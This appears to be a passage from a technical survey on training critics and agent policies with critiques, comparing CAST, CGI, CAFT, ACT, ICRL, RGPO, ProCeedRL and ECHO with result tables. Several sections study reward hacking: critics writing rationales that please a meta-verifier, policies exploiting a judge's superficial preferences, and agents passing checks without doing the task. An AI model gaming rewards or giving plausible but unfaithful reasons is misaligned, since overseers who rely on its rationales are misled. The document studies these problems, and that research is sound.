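R_format is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. If the meta-verifier gives the analysis with the imaginary division by zero a rating of 0, the whole reward is 0, even though the score of 0.5 was right.

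The average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same. Comparing only the scores would have missed this improvement. However, the ratings came from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward, so part of the rise may reflect the critic learning to write analyses that this model rates highly.

A similar check should work for customer service, because confirming a stated fault is easier than finding one. If the critic writes that the customer never agreed to the lamp refund, a second model only has to look for a yes in the customer's messages. But the check would pass a rationale that mentions the missing yes and overlooks the wrong order, because the missing yes is real and enough to justify the verdict.

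*AgentHallu* (2026) tests explanations of agents' mistakes more directly. A model explains what caused a hallucination in an agent's trajectory, and a judge model scores the explanation from 1 to 5 against a human-written one. An explanation gets a 1 if it misses the cause and cites fabricated evidence, and a 2 if it blames a real but later error. A test that only checks whether the model identified the faulty step would mark both as wrong. The scale only measures correctness, so a critic could get a 5 for an explanation that had nothing to do with how it reached its verdict.

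### What overseers and training need

An overseer who reads a rationale instead of the whole conversation needs it to be true. If the critic approves the lamp refund and writes that the customer agreed to it, an employee who trusts this will let the refund through even if the customer didn't agree. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found a similar effect in 14 models acting as judges, which rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Explanations written to persuade were no more effective than plain ones. The judges accepted 36–39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation once a plausible one was added, compared with 10% when the added explanation didn't support the answer. People may react differently from models, but a critic can mislead its reader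 without trying to deceive.

To predict the critic's later verdicts, the overseer also needs its rationales to be faithful. Suppose the critic objects to large refunds but always writes that the customer has not confirmed. If every refund it has rejected so far was both large and unconfirmed, its stated reasons have all been correct. The overseer would then expect it to reject a small unconfirmed refund too, but the critic would allow it.

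A false reason can still be useful in training if the agent does better after reading it. But when the critic's verdict is the reward, bad reasons can be a warning sign. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that compare two chat responses, explain their choice and then give a verdict. It measured how often a model gave the correct verdict but missed the main reason in a reference explanation. In the paper's example, a model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but praises the reply for its bulleted list.

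Two of these judges had almost the same verdict accuracy on a test called HelpSteer3, at 74.1% and 74.7%, but the first gave unsound reasons for 40% of its correct verdicts and the second for 59%. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same policy. The policy improved with the first judge but got much worse with the second, even though its reward kept rising. It had probably learned to produce whatever superficial features the second judge was actually rewarding.

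Training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons worse in five of six comparisons. For Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. It fell to 29.2% when the judge was rewarded only if both its verdict and its reasons were right. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that reasons got worse under verdict-only training, and its combined reward raised agreement with human reasons from 25% to 37%.

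Lai and colleagues measured how often each judge gave both a correct verdict and a sound reason. On HelpSteer3, this share had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained policy's performance, compared with 0.37 for verdict accuracy alone. These correlations come from only a handful of judges, several of them versions of the same model. Soundness was also measured against reasons from another model, Gemini 3 Pro, so the measure may penalise a sound reason that Gemini didn't give. The effect was smaller in the direct comparison. A policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 59.4 across eight benchmarks when the judge had learned from verdicts alone, and 61.7 when it had also learned to give sound reasons.

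## Fine-tuning the policy on critiques

Having a critic check every action before execution roughly doubles the number of model calls, and each rejected action adds more. If the policy is trained on critiques, it might propose fewer invalid actions and no longer need a critic.

### What the policy reads and what it learns to produce

CAST, by Saeidi and colleagues, adds critiques to the conversations that the policy imitates. CGI, by Yang and colleagues, trains the policy to revise an action after reading critiques of it. CAFT, by Zeng and colleagues, trains the policy to write the critique itself. *Agentic Critical Training* (ACT), by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), rewards the policy for picking the better of two actions and then fine-tunes it on an expert's actions. Neither step uses ready-made critiques.

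Suppose the right move at step 14 of the shop conversation is to ask the customer to confirm a refund on the kettle. The four methods would teach it in these ways:

| Method | What the policy reads | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | The conversation, with critiques of earlier actions | The question about the kettle |
| CGI | The conversation and critiques of possible actions, including the lamp refund | The question about the kettle |
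| CAFT | The conversation, the lamp refund and a message calling it a mistake | An explanation of the mistake, then the question |
| ACT | The conversation and two options, the lamp refund and the question | Its own reasoning, then the choice of the question |

CAST and CGI use the critique only as input and compute no loss on its words, so the policy never learns to write one. At run time, CGI's policy still has a critic, CAFT's and ACT's policies act without one, and CAST's can act with or without one.

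### Learning from conversations that contain critiques

CAST's policy trains on the successful conversations in which the trained critic checked Qwen3-32B's actions. If the critic rejected the lamp refund and the agent asked about the kettle instead, the question becomes a_14. The loss is

L_policy = −Σ_τ Σ_t log π(a_t | h̃_t, o_t, K)

where τ runs over those conversations and h̃_t is the history with the critic's rationales and verdicts added. With the plain history h_t in place of h̃_t, this would be the loss of rejection fine-tuning. By the paper's definition, each critique joins the history together with the accepted action. At step 14 the policy therefore learns to ask the question straight away, without first proposing the refund and reading an objection.

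The table gives pass^1 and pass^4 as percentages. All training used retail tasks. The telecom and telehealth tasks come from τ-Trait, an extension of τ-bench with more varied simulated customers.

| Policy | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 7.2 / 6.1 | 32.5 / 24.0 | 25.0 / 11.1 | 22.5 / 10.0 |
| 4B, rejection fine-tuning | 27.6 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 8.0 | 31.2 / 16.6 | 30.0 / 20.0 |
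| 4B, CAST | 26.1 / 16.5 | 19.0 / 12.0 | 26.4 / 16.7 | 33.8 / 30.0 |
| 4B, CAST with critic | 28.3 / 9.6 | 27.5 / 10.0 | 29.2 / 16.7 | 28.8 / 20.0 |
| 8B, untrained | 14.1 / 5.2 | 13.5 / 8.0 | 31.9 / 5.6 | 32.5 / 20.0 |
| 8B, rejection fine-tuning | 27.6 / 12.2 | 14.0 / 6.0 | 29.2 / 11.1 | 37.5 / 30.0 |
| 8B, CAST | 30.0 / 14.8 | 9.5 / 6.0 | 30.6 / 11.1 | 37.5 / 30.0 |
| 8B, CAST with critic | 29.8 / 13.0 | 20.5 / 12.0 | 38.9 / 27.8 | 32.5 / 25.0 |

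On retail tasks, the 4B CAST policy succeeded slightly less often than the one from rejection fine-tuning, in about 120 of 460 attempts compared with about 127 (115 tasks, four attempts each). It solved more tasks on all four attempts, 19 compared with 14, but a difference of five tasks could be luck. The number of tasks the 8B policy solved on all four attempts also rose, but only by three.

The 4B policy was also more consistent than Qwen3-32B, the much larger model that produced its training conversations. Saeidi and colleagues got a pass^4 of at most 13.1% from Qwen3-32B, although its pass^1 in the same setup was 35.0%. In the camera exchange task, the untrained 8B model failed all four attempts, while the 8B CAST policy succeeded in all four without a critic because it asked the customer before making the exchange.

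Outside retail, Saeidi and colleagues report average gains over the untrained models of 3.7 points in pass^1 and 5.1 in pass^4. Those averages include a large loss on airline tasks, where the 4B model's pass^1 fell from 32.5% before training to 19.0% after CAST. Rejection fine-tuning lowered it further, to 13.5%, so the drop probably comes from training on retail conversations rather than from the critiques in them. The untrained model's score may also have been inflated, because an agent that changes nothing passes the database check when the right response is to refuse a request. Across the three domains outside retail and both model sizes, the CAST policies without a critic averaged the same pass^1 as the untrained models, so the gain in pass^1 depends on running the critic too.

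The critic did not always help. It lowered the 4B policy's retail pass^4 from 16.5% to 9.6%, which is worse than rejection fine-tuning, while pass^1 rose to 28.3%. The policy succeeded more often overall but solved only 11 tasks in all four attempts. One possible reason is that the critic rejects an action in one attempt and accepts a similar one in the next, which makes the attempts less alike. Ignoring the critic's rejections is a less likely cause, because CAST policies kept a rejected action only about half as often as untrained agents did. On telecom tasks, the critic raised the 8B policy's pass^4 from 11.1% to 27.8%, but that is a change from two tasks to five out of 18.

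Saeidi and colleagues use rejection fine-tuning as a baseline to separate the effect of critiques from the effect of training on successful conversations. It does so only partly, because the critic also changed which actions ran, and therefore which conversations succeeded and entered the training data. Training a policy on the same conversations with the critiques deleted would show whether reading them matters, but the paper reports no such test.

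### Learning to act on a critique

A policy that works with a critic must be able to revise its actions in response to objections. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning did little to improve this ability. Their untrained actor, Llama-3-8B, averaged 12.7 points alone across the web shop, the science game and the crafting game, and 61.4 with the trained critic's advice. Fine-tuning on expert trajectories raised its score without advice by 39 points, to 51.7, but raised its score with advice by less than one point, to 62.2.

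CGI therefore trains the actor on pairs of critiques and revised actions. Yang and colleagues keep only the successful runs and minimise

L_actor = −β { E[log π(τ | x)] + E[log π(a′_t | h_t, crit_t)] } − (1 − β) E[log π(y | x)]

where E is an average over the data and x is the instruction. The first term covers whole trajectories, both the expert's and the actor's own successes. The second covers the revised actions a′_t, given the history and the critiques crit_t. The last uses ordinary chat replies y, to stop the model from losing its general abilities. The constant β balances the agent data against the chat data.

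The process is repeated three times. The improved actor collects new data in each round, but training restarts from the original model to avoid overfitting. The number of critique-action pairs grows from 3,550 in the first round to 6,264 in the third as the actor solves more tasks.

Yang and colleagues removed one kind of training data at a time from the first round. Removing the critique-action pairs caused the largest of the three drops, lowering the average score from 68.5 to 50.4. The score fell by 5.4 points in the web shop, 22 in the crafting game and 27 in the science game. The untrained actor had scored 61.4 with a critic, so training only on the remaining trajectories and chat seems to have made the actor worse at using critiques.

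The critic guided the actor in all of these tests, so the ablation measures how well the actor uses advice, not how well it acts alone. The same is true of the final result. After three rounds, the actor and critic together averaged 74.2, compared with 58.2 for an actor trained repeatedly on its own successes without critiques. Nearly all of the difference came from the science and crafting games. In the web shop, the actor without critiques scored slightly higher (78.2 against 76.2).

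The trained actor made most of its revisions early. Yang and colleagues divided each trajectory into five stages and measured how often a critique changed the action in each. The rate was highest in the first stage and fell sharply afterwards. Between the first and third rounds of training, the first-stage rate rose by 8 to 18 points, depending on the environment. The critiques seem to save the actor from unproductive searches at the start of a task. The pattern might differ in the shop, where the worst mistakes tend to be refunds and exchanges late in the conversation.

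### Learning to write the critique

CAFT trains the policy on its own trajectories. If the annotating model approves an action, the policy learns to repeat it in the same context. If the annotating model objects, the mistake stays in the context, followed by a fixed message that a coach has flagged it. The policy then learns to write the annotator's one-sentence critique and the corrected action. For the lamp refund, the target might be "I refunded the lamp order, but the customer wants to return the kettle and has not agreed to a refund," followed by the question about the kettle.

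Zeng and colleagues minimise

L = −Σ w Σ_j log π(z_j | q, z_{<j})

where q is the context, z_j is the j-th token of the target, and the weight w is 1 for a wrong action and 0.1 for a right one. The low weight reflects how many more right actions there are. Raising it to 0.5 cost two agents 7.2 and 5.6 points. Leaving out the right actions altogether cost one of them 7.1 points, probably because that agent saw nothing except mistakes and forgot how to behave in ordinary steps.

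The agent has neither the coach nor the flag at run time, so learning to explain mistakes after the fact helps only if it also teaches the agent to avoid them.

The experiments compare four targets for the wrong actions, using the same trajectories and annotations for all of them. In the simplest, the mistake disappears from the context and the policy learns the corrected action in its place. The other three keep the mistake and train on the correction, the critique or both. Zeng and colleagues tested each agent 16 times on 60 held-out airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench, and 16 times on 100 purchases in WebShop, the simulated web shop. Success rates are in per cent:

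| Agent and environment | Untrained | Correction, mistake removed | Correction, mistake kept | Critique only | Critique and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, τ² | 24.5 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, τ² | 42.4 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, τ² | 65.1 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, τ² | 47.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, WebShop | 43.1 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
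| Gemma 4 E4B, WebShop | 42.1 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 53.1 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, WebShop | 24.3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| Average | 42.8 | 51.2 | 52.5 | 57.4 | 59.5 |

Full CAFT beat training on corrected actions with the mistake removed in all eight settings, by 8.4 points on average. Nemotron in WebShop gained 27 points, and without that setting the average gain is 5.6 points. Training on the critique alone beat training on the correction alone by 5.0 points on average, or by 3.1 without the same setting. Some of the differences are only one or two points, too small to mean much with 60 or 100 tasks, but they are all in the same direction.

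Gemma 4 31B also wrote all the annotations, so in its two rows the model learned from critiques of its own actions. It improved by 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop. It had seen privileged information as the annotator, so these gains don't show that a model can improve by criticising itself without that information. But a developer with good records of past tasks might not need a stronger model as the annotator.

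A second round of training, on new trajectories from the improved agents, raised all four WebShop scores by an average of 5.3 points. On τ²-Bench, it slightly raised the scores of the two smallest Gemma models, but Gemma 4 31B fell from 69.4% to 65.4% and Nemotron from 60.3% to 58.8%.

Zeng and colleagues also checked whether the agents made fewer of the mistakes they had learned to explain. They had the annotator monitor the agents on held-out tasks and replace every action it judged wrong. CAFT reduced replacements per WebShop attempt from 5.99 to 2.66 for Nemotron and from 4.77 to 3.73 for Gemma 4 E2B. But with the annotator's help, the trained agents succeeded less often in WebShop than the untrained ones; Nemotron's success rate fell from 81% to 75%. The mistakes that remained after training were apparently ones the annotator missed or could not repair.

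### Copying a stronger agent

The usual alternative to critiques is to fine-tune a small agent on complete trajectories from a stronger one. In WebShop, the expert, Gemma 4 31B, solved 53.1% of the tasks, but the three smaller agents trained on its trajectories solved only 15.0% to 19.1%, fewer than before training. They kept searching for products until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agents had copied how the expert explores but not how it decides to stop. With CAFT, the same three agents solved 58.9% to 65.3%. They could outperform the expert because the annotator knew the right product and the expert did not.

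Imitation worked much better on τ²-Bench than on WebShop, scoring 50.4% and 53.8% with the two smallest Gemma models, slightly above CAFT. Nemotron did better with CAFT, at 60.3% against 53.3%. An even mixture of expert trajectories and CAFT data was best for the two Gemma models, at 53.7% and 60.1%, but Nemotron scored lower with it than with CAFT alone, at 56.0%. Imitation can therefore fail badly, as it did on WebShop, but training on critiques is not always better.

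Developers often use supervised fine-tuning to prepare a policy for reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues compared three starting points on τ²-Bench by running 300 steps of GRPO on Nemotron from the untrained model, the imitation model and the CAFT model. The run from the CAFT model finished about 5 points above both others on held-out tasks, and needed only about 60 steps to match the best result from the untrained model. The run from the imitation model earned more reward during training than the run from the untrained model but did no better on held-out tasks. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the imitation model had memorised patterns from the expert's solutions to the training tasks, and that reinforcement learning then strengthened those patterns. The result is promising, but it comes from one comparison on a single model.

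### Learning to choose between two actions

ACT starts from expert trajectories and adds one alternative to each step. The untrained policy proposes an action, and Liu and colleagues discard it if it matches the expert's. Otherwise they show the policy both actions in random order and ask it to think about which is better. GRPO then trains the policy with the reward

R = R_acc + R_adm + R_fmt

R_acc is 1 if the policy picks the expert's action. R_adm is 0.1 if it names another action that the environment permits, and R_fmt is −0.5 if it fails to mark its choice in the required format. Nothing in the reward depends on the reasoning. The policy then trains by ordinary imitation, with the loss

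L_IL = −E[log π(a | s)]

where a is the expert's action and s is the context. A final round of reinforcement learning on whole tasks is optional, and the finished agent never sees pairs of actions.

The labels take little effort to produce because the method assumes that the expert's action is better than the policy's. This is usually safe in a household game with a short list of permitted moves, but it would be riskier in customer service, which Liu and colleagues did not test. If the expert asks the customer to confirm the kettle refund and the policy proposes an equally good question in other words, ACT still counts the policy's question as the wrong choice.

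The ACT experiments used ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, the science game that Yang and colleagues used. Putting ACT before imitation raised the scores of two models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, by an average of 5.9 points. When reinforcement learning followed, the average gain was 4.1 points. Doubling the imitation training left Qwen3-8B's ScienceWorld score at 22.0, while dividing the same amount of training between ACT and imitation raised it to 32.9.

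The most informative tests change only the first stage. All the versions below use Qwen3-8B and continue with imitation and reinforcement learning, and all but the first use the same pairs of actions. The figures are success rates, or scores out of 100 for ScienceWorld:

| First stage | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | WebShop | ScienceWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 | 63.8 |
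| Fine-tuning on the right choice | 94.8 | 92.8 | 37.7 | 30.1 | 63.8 |
| DPO, preferring the expert's action | 93.6 | 90.1 | 41.4 | 33.6 | 64.6 |
| ACT without reasoning | 94.5 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 28.1 | 63.4 |
| ACT | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 | 66.3 |

Choosing the better action without first writing reasons brought no gain on average, while writing reasons first brought a gain of 2.5 points. DPO gained about a third as much without any written reasons. These differences are small, and the reported error bars come from repeated tests, not repeated training, so another training run might change the ranking.

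Liu and colleagues also tested whether the policy's written reasons affect its choices. On 400 new pairs of household actions, the policy picked the expert's action 86.5% of the time after the ACT stage, and 80.8% when it had to choose without writing anything. They then inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the other action, as if the policy had written it. The untrained model followed the wrong argument in 82% of cases and the trained one in 28%. So the reasons somewhat influence the policy's choice, but it can usually pick the expert's action without them, and often picks it despite a bad argument.

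### Does an explanation teach more than a correction?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that critiques give an agent a stronger training signal than corrected actions. Their comparison is the most direct evidence available for agents, and training on critiques worked better in every setting. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret, because a good critique often contains the correction and may hold more information about the task. For example, a policy that learns to write that the customer wants to return the kettle and has not agreed can work out what it should have done. From the corrected action, a question about the kettle, it can't tell whether the problem was the wrong order, the lack of agreement or both.

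The training weights may also have favoured CAFT. Zeng and colleagues report tuning the weight on right actions for the full method only, and they used the same value for the alternatives. Training on corrections alone might have done better with a different weight.

Training on explanations can also make a policy worse, as the baselines in ACT's experiments show. In Early Experience, the policy imitates a written reflection on why the expert's action is better, followed by that action. In SAND, it imitates a longer deliberation over several candidate actions. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, Olmo-3-7B reached 62.6% with plain imitation, but only 42.6% with Early Experience and 36.9% with SAND. Agent-R, which adds reflections to trajectories that begin with the policy's own mistake, reached 66.4%. This might mean that policies learn more from explanations of their own mistakes, which CAFT also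 uses. But with Qwen3-8B, Agent-R did worse than plain imitation in both WebShop and ScienceWorld.

CAFT also differs from Early Experience and SAND in when the policy writes its explanation. Its policy writes a critique only after the coach's flag, which never appears at run time, so the agent's normal way of acting stays the same. Early Experience and SAND train the policy to write an explanation just before it acts, so a poor explanation from a small model may lead to a worse action.

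Studies of mathematics problems disagree as well. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o either answer 50,000 questions or criticise existing answers to them. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each set. The copy trained on critiques averaged 57.1% on six tests, compared with 50.4% for the one trained on GPT-4o's answers.

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, did not find this advantage with Llama-3.1-8B as the student and a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the teacher. On five mathematics tests, the student averaged 43.7% after learning the teacher's answers and 41.5% after learning to write its critiques, hardly better than the 41.3% it scored untrained. Their own method, CGD, gives the student its flawed answer y′ and the teacher's critique, and trains it to write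 the improved answer ŷ:

L = −E[log π(ŷ | x, y′, crit)]

where x is the question. CGD scored 5.4 points higher than training on critiques as targets. The critique is an input, as in CGI, but the student works without one afterwards. These results suggest that critiques can help training even when the model never learns to write them. CAFT's comparison has no version that works this way, with the critique in the context and only the corrected action as the target.

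### The rival account: more text from the teacher

CAFT's gain might come from the extra text in its training targets, regardless of what the critiques say. A target with a critique and a correction is longer than one with a correction alone. Because the loss is summed over tokens, each wrong action then supplies more text from the annotating model and has more weight in training.

Wang and colleagues tested this possibility in mathematics by training on shorter critiques. The score fell from 57.1% to 55.2% but stayed well above the 50.4% from imitating answers, so length might account for about 2 points of the 6.7-point gain over imitation. Critique quality mattered more, since the score was 52.0% with critiques from the weaker GPT-4o mini.

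For agents, the evidence against the rival account is indirect. CAFT's critiques are only one sentence long, and a corrected action may be just as long if it is a message to a customer or a tool call with several arguments. The critique-only targets may therefore be no longer than the correction-only ones, though Zeng and colleagues do not give their lengths. When they withheld privileged information from the annotator, the trained agents did worse, even though the annotator still wrote one sentence and a correction for each mistake. This suggests that content matters, but the corrections could have become worse as well as the critiques. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues likewise attribute CGD's gains to how specific and relevant the feedback is.

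ACT's first stage uses no teacher text beyond the expert's actions, so longer teacher text can't explain its gains. However, ACT rewards choices through reinforcement learning, so its results are little evidence of what a policy gets from imitating critiques.

A simple test could check directly whether the explanations cause CAFT's gains. For each wrong action, a developer could replace the critique with a sentence of the same length by the same annotator that only describes the action, such as "I issued a refund for an order that contains a desk lamp." Another version could attach a real critique of a different mistake. If the agents improved as much with either replacement, the explanations would not be the cause. Until someone runs such a test, the safest reading is that adding a critique to a correction usually helps an agent, for reasons that are still unclear. Zeng and colleagues themselves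 say that developing a theory of why it works is an open problem.

### Damage to other abilities

Training a model to write critiques can also weaken its other abilities. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, dropped from 76.9% to 55.6% after training on critiques as targets, while CGD avoided the loss. They attribute the drop to the critique targets, because a model that learns to answer with critiques drifts away from the format users ask for. Wang and colleagues started with a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so it had much less of this ability to lose. They saw a small improvement on the same test, from 26.6% to 33.5%.

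Imitating short actions has a similar risk. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on household actions lowered its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 51.5% to 44.6%. After the ACT stage alone, the score was 53.4%. CAFT may be less likely to cause such a drop because it keeps the policy's own correct actions in the training data, but Zeng and colleagues tested their agents only on shopping and customer service.

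## Critiques inside reinforcement learning

CAST and CAFT collect their critiques before the policy trains on them. In reinforcement learning, each batch of attempts comes from the newly updated policy. A critic can comment on an attempt during this loop, and the policy then tries again with the advice. This helps most when every attempt in a GRPO group fails. If the shop's agent refunds the lamp all eight times, one critique that leads it to refund the kettle instead produces a success that training can reinforce.

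A changing policy also creates new problems. The policy may learn to succeed only when given a critique, the critic's advice may stop being useful as the policy improves, and the policy may learn to pass the critic's checks without doing the task.

### Dependence on critiques

Suppose the agent refunds the lamp, reads a critique with instructions to find the kettle's order and ask for confirmation, and succeeds on its second attempt. The agent sampled that attempt from π(y | q, c), where q is the task, c is the critique and y is the text the agent writes. In the real shop, the agent has no critique and samples from π(y | q). Training it to succeed more often when given the critique may therefore do little to improve its performance there.

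One option is to delete the critique from the context before training on the improved attempt. One drawback is that the policy then trains on text it would rarely have written from the task alone. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, early studies deleted the critique, while later ones kept it so that the model would learn to turn criticism into a correction. CAST also keeps the critique.

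Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ICRL*, correct for this mismatch token by token. One model plays both the agent and the critic, using different prompts. When an attempt fails, the critic reads it and writes some tips, and the agent starts the task again. Training then removes the tips from the context and multiplies each token's contribution by

w_t = π(y_t | q, y_{<t}) / π(y_t | q, c, y_{<t})

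with an upper limit of 2. Both probabilities come from the version of the policy that made the attempt. If the agent picks the kettle's order with probability 0.9 after reading the critique and 0.09 without it, that choice gets a weight of 0.1. A greeting that is equally likely either way gets a weight of 1.

The weight cancels the critique's effect on how often the policy chooses a token, so the average update toward choosing the kettle is about the same as if the policy had reached that point and chosen unaided. The critique still helps because nearly every attempt then contains the right choice, though at a tenth of the weight. Without the critique, all eight attempts in a group would miss the kettle 47% of the time, and the agent would learn nothing from that group. The correction is partial because it ignores how the critique influenced the text before each token.

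The critic earns a reward of 1 if the next attempt succeeds, and otherwise a reward equal to the change in score. Lin and colleagues compare the critic's rewards only with each other, and do the same for the agent's, because the two kinds of reward measure different things.

Qwen3-8B, tested without a critic, averaged 57.8% on household, shopping and search tasks after ICRL, compared with 52.8% after GRPO. An earlier method that also trains on critiques but keeps the critic fixed reached 56.6%. On ALFWorld, success was 82.5% with GRPO, 88.0% with ICRL without the weights and 90.5% with the full method. On WebShop, the figures were 71.5%, 73.0% and 76.0%. The weights therefore account for less than a third of the gain on ALFWorld and two thirds of it on WebShop, though differences of two or three points could partly be luck.

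The trained critic remains useful if the developer keeps it. With its tips, the same agent reached 95.0% on ALFWorld, about the same as with tips from the much larger Qwen3-32B (94.5%). The critic's tips averaged 57 tokens, while Qwen3-32B's averaged 527.

### Guided answers under the original prompt

Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO), also delete the guidance before training, but they don't reduce the weight of unlikely tokens. Their guidance consists of pieces of reference solutions to mathematics problems, not critiques of an agent. The policy first answers each problem without help. If every answer is wrong, the method reveals one more piece of the solution the next time the problem comes up, and if any answer is right, it hides one. A guided answer enters the training data only if it earns a higher reward than all the unguided answers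 to the same problem. The loss is

L = L_RL − λ E[log π(ỹ | x)]

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss on the unguided answers, x is the original prompt without the hint, ỹ is an accepted guided answer, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

The benefit is largest on problems that the policy almost never solves. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time alone and 50% of the time with a hint, four unguided attempts and four with the hint produce at least one success 94% of the time, compared with 8% for eight unguided attempts. With four unguided attempts per problem, the hints start to shrink, on average, once the policy solves the problem alone about 16% of the time.

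A simulation by Phan and colleagues shows most clearly that a policy can become dependent on seeing the solution. A policy that always trained with the full solution in view scored 1% without it, the same as guessing. RGPO reached 99.5% on the same hard problems, while GRPO without hints stayed at 0%. The reference solutions were deliberately wrong about three of the eight kinds of difficult choice, so imitating them directly reached only 12.8%. Accepting guided answers without checking their reward did about as badly. With the check, an average of 7.4 accepted answers per run was enough. On four real mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8% after RGPO and 19.7% after GRPO.

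Using this method to train agents would carry a risk that is hard to see in mathematics. Suppose a hint contains the kettle's order number and the agent uses it without looking up the order. The refund succeeds, so the reward check accepts the attempt. The hint is then deleted, so the policy would learn to supply an order number it has never seen, which is a hallucination by Saeidi and colleagues' definition. ICRL's weights would give that number almost no influence on training, because the policy would have been very unlikely to guess it without the hint.

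### Rewinding a poor step

Both ICRL and RGPO wait for an attempt to end. *ProCeedRL* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) intervenes during the attempt, because one bad action often leads to others. For example, a vague search fills the agent's context with irrelevant pages, which make its next search worse.

After each action, a critic writes a critique and rates the action from 0 to 10. If the rating is 3 or lower, the method restores the task to its state before the action. A model then uses the critique to write a better action, and the attempt continues from there. The critic normally reads the result of the action before rating it, so the rating isn't a judgement of validity. When an action can't be undone, such as a real refund, the critic rates the proposed action without seeing its result.

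Half of each training group comes from this procedure and half from the policy working by itself. The recorded attempt leaves out the critique, so the policy learns to take the better action without needing a critique first. Each token of a corrected action gets the weight p(1 − p), where p is its current probability under the policy. The weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, so training concentrates on tokens with intermediate probabilities. If the attempt still fails, training skips the corrected actions, because penalising the policy for another model's choices could make training unstable.

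On five sets of search questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 37.3% after this training and 33.5% after DAPO with a similar amount of generated text. The advantage was smaller on unfamiliar ALFWorld households, where the scores were 55.2% and 53.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the successful corrected attempts did better than both there, at 59.0%.

In those ALFWorld results, the untrained model solved 47.1% of the tasks alone and 69.2% when it acted as its own critic and rewound its poor steps. The best trained policy solved 59.0% without a critic, so it kept roughly half of the 22-point benefit.

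Correcting more steps made the policy worse. When Gao and colleagues rewound about twice as many actions in the search tasks, accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 29.5% to 19.1%, below DAPO's 23.6%. Rewriting an adequate action can make it worse. Each corrected attempt also takes as much compute as 1.8 to 2.5 ordinary ones.

### Staleness and ECHO

A critic that learned from an early version of the policy may keep warning about mistakes that the policy no longer makes. Caddie avoids this during training by keeping its agent frozen. ECHO, the system in *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), instead updates the critic and the policy together.

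The policy attempts a task and receives a score s_o between 0 and 1. The critic reads the whole attempt, the score and the scoring rules, and writes eight critiques. The policy then starts the task again once with each critique, and each new attempt receives a score s_r. GRPO updates the policy using these new scores. It updates the critic using the reward

r_c = ln((1 − s_o + η) / (1 − s_r + η))

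where η is 0.1. An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns ln(1.00/0.95), or about 0.05. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns ln(0.20/0.15), or about 0.29, which is more than five times as much. Li and colleagues want the critic to keep looking for small faults in attempts that are already good, and a plain difference in scores would treat the two improvements as equal.

However, GRPO undoes much of this. All eight critiques in a group concern the same attempt, so they share the same s_o, and subtracting the group's average reward removes it. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the overall size of the rewards, so a group in which half the critiques get 0.05 and half get 0 has the same advantages as one in which half get 0.29 and half get 0.

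The logarithm still affects comparisons within a group. If three critiques lead to scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, a reward based on the plain difference gives them advantages of −1.39, +0.46 and +0.93. ECHO's reward gives −1.31, +0.18 and +1.12, which doubles the gap between the critiques that led to 0.9 and 1.0. The logarithm makes no difference in tasks like ALFWorld, where every score is 0 or 1. Li and colleagues tested the plain difference with Qwen3-4B on the two tasks with partial scores, WebShop and the science game (SciWorld). Results with ECHO's reward were 3.3 points better on WebShop and 4.3 points better on SciWorld.

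The main results compare ECHO with GRPO and with a version of ECHO whose critic never changes. The figures are scores out of 100:

| Model and training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |
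| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen critic | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECHO | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 | 79.0 |

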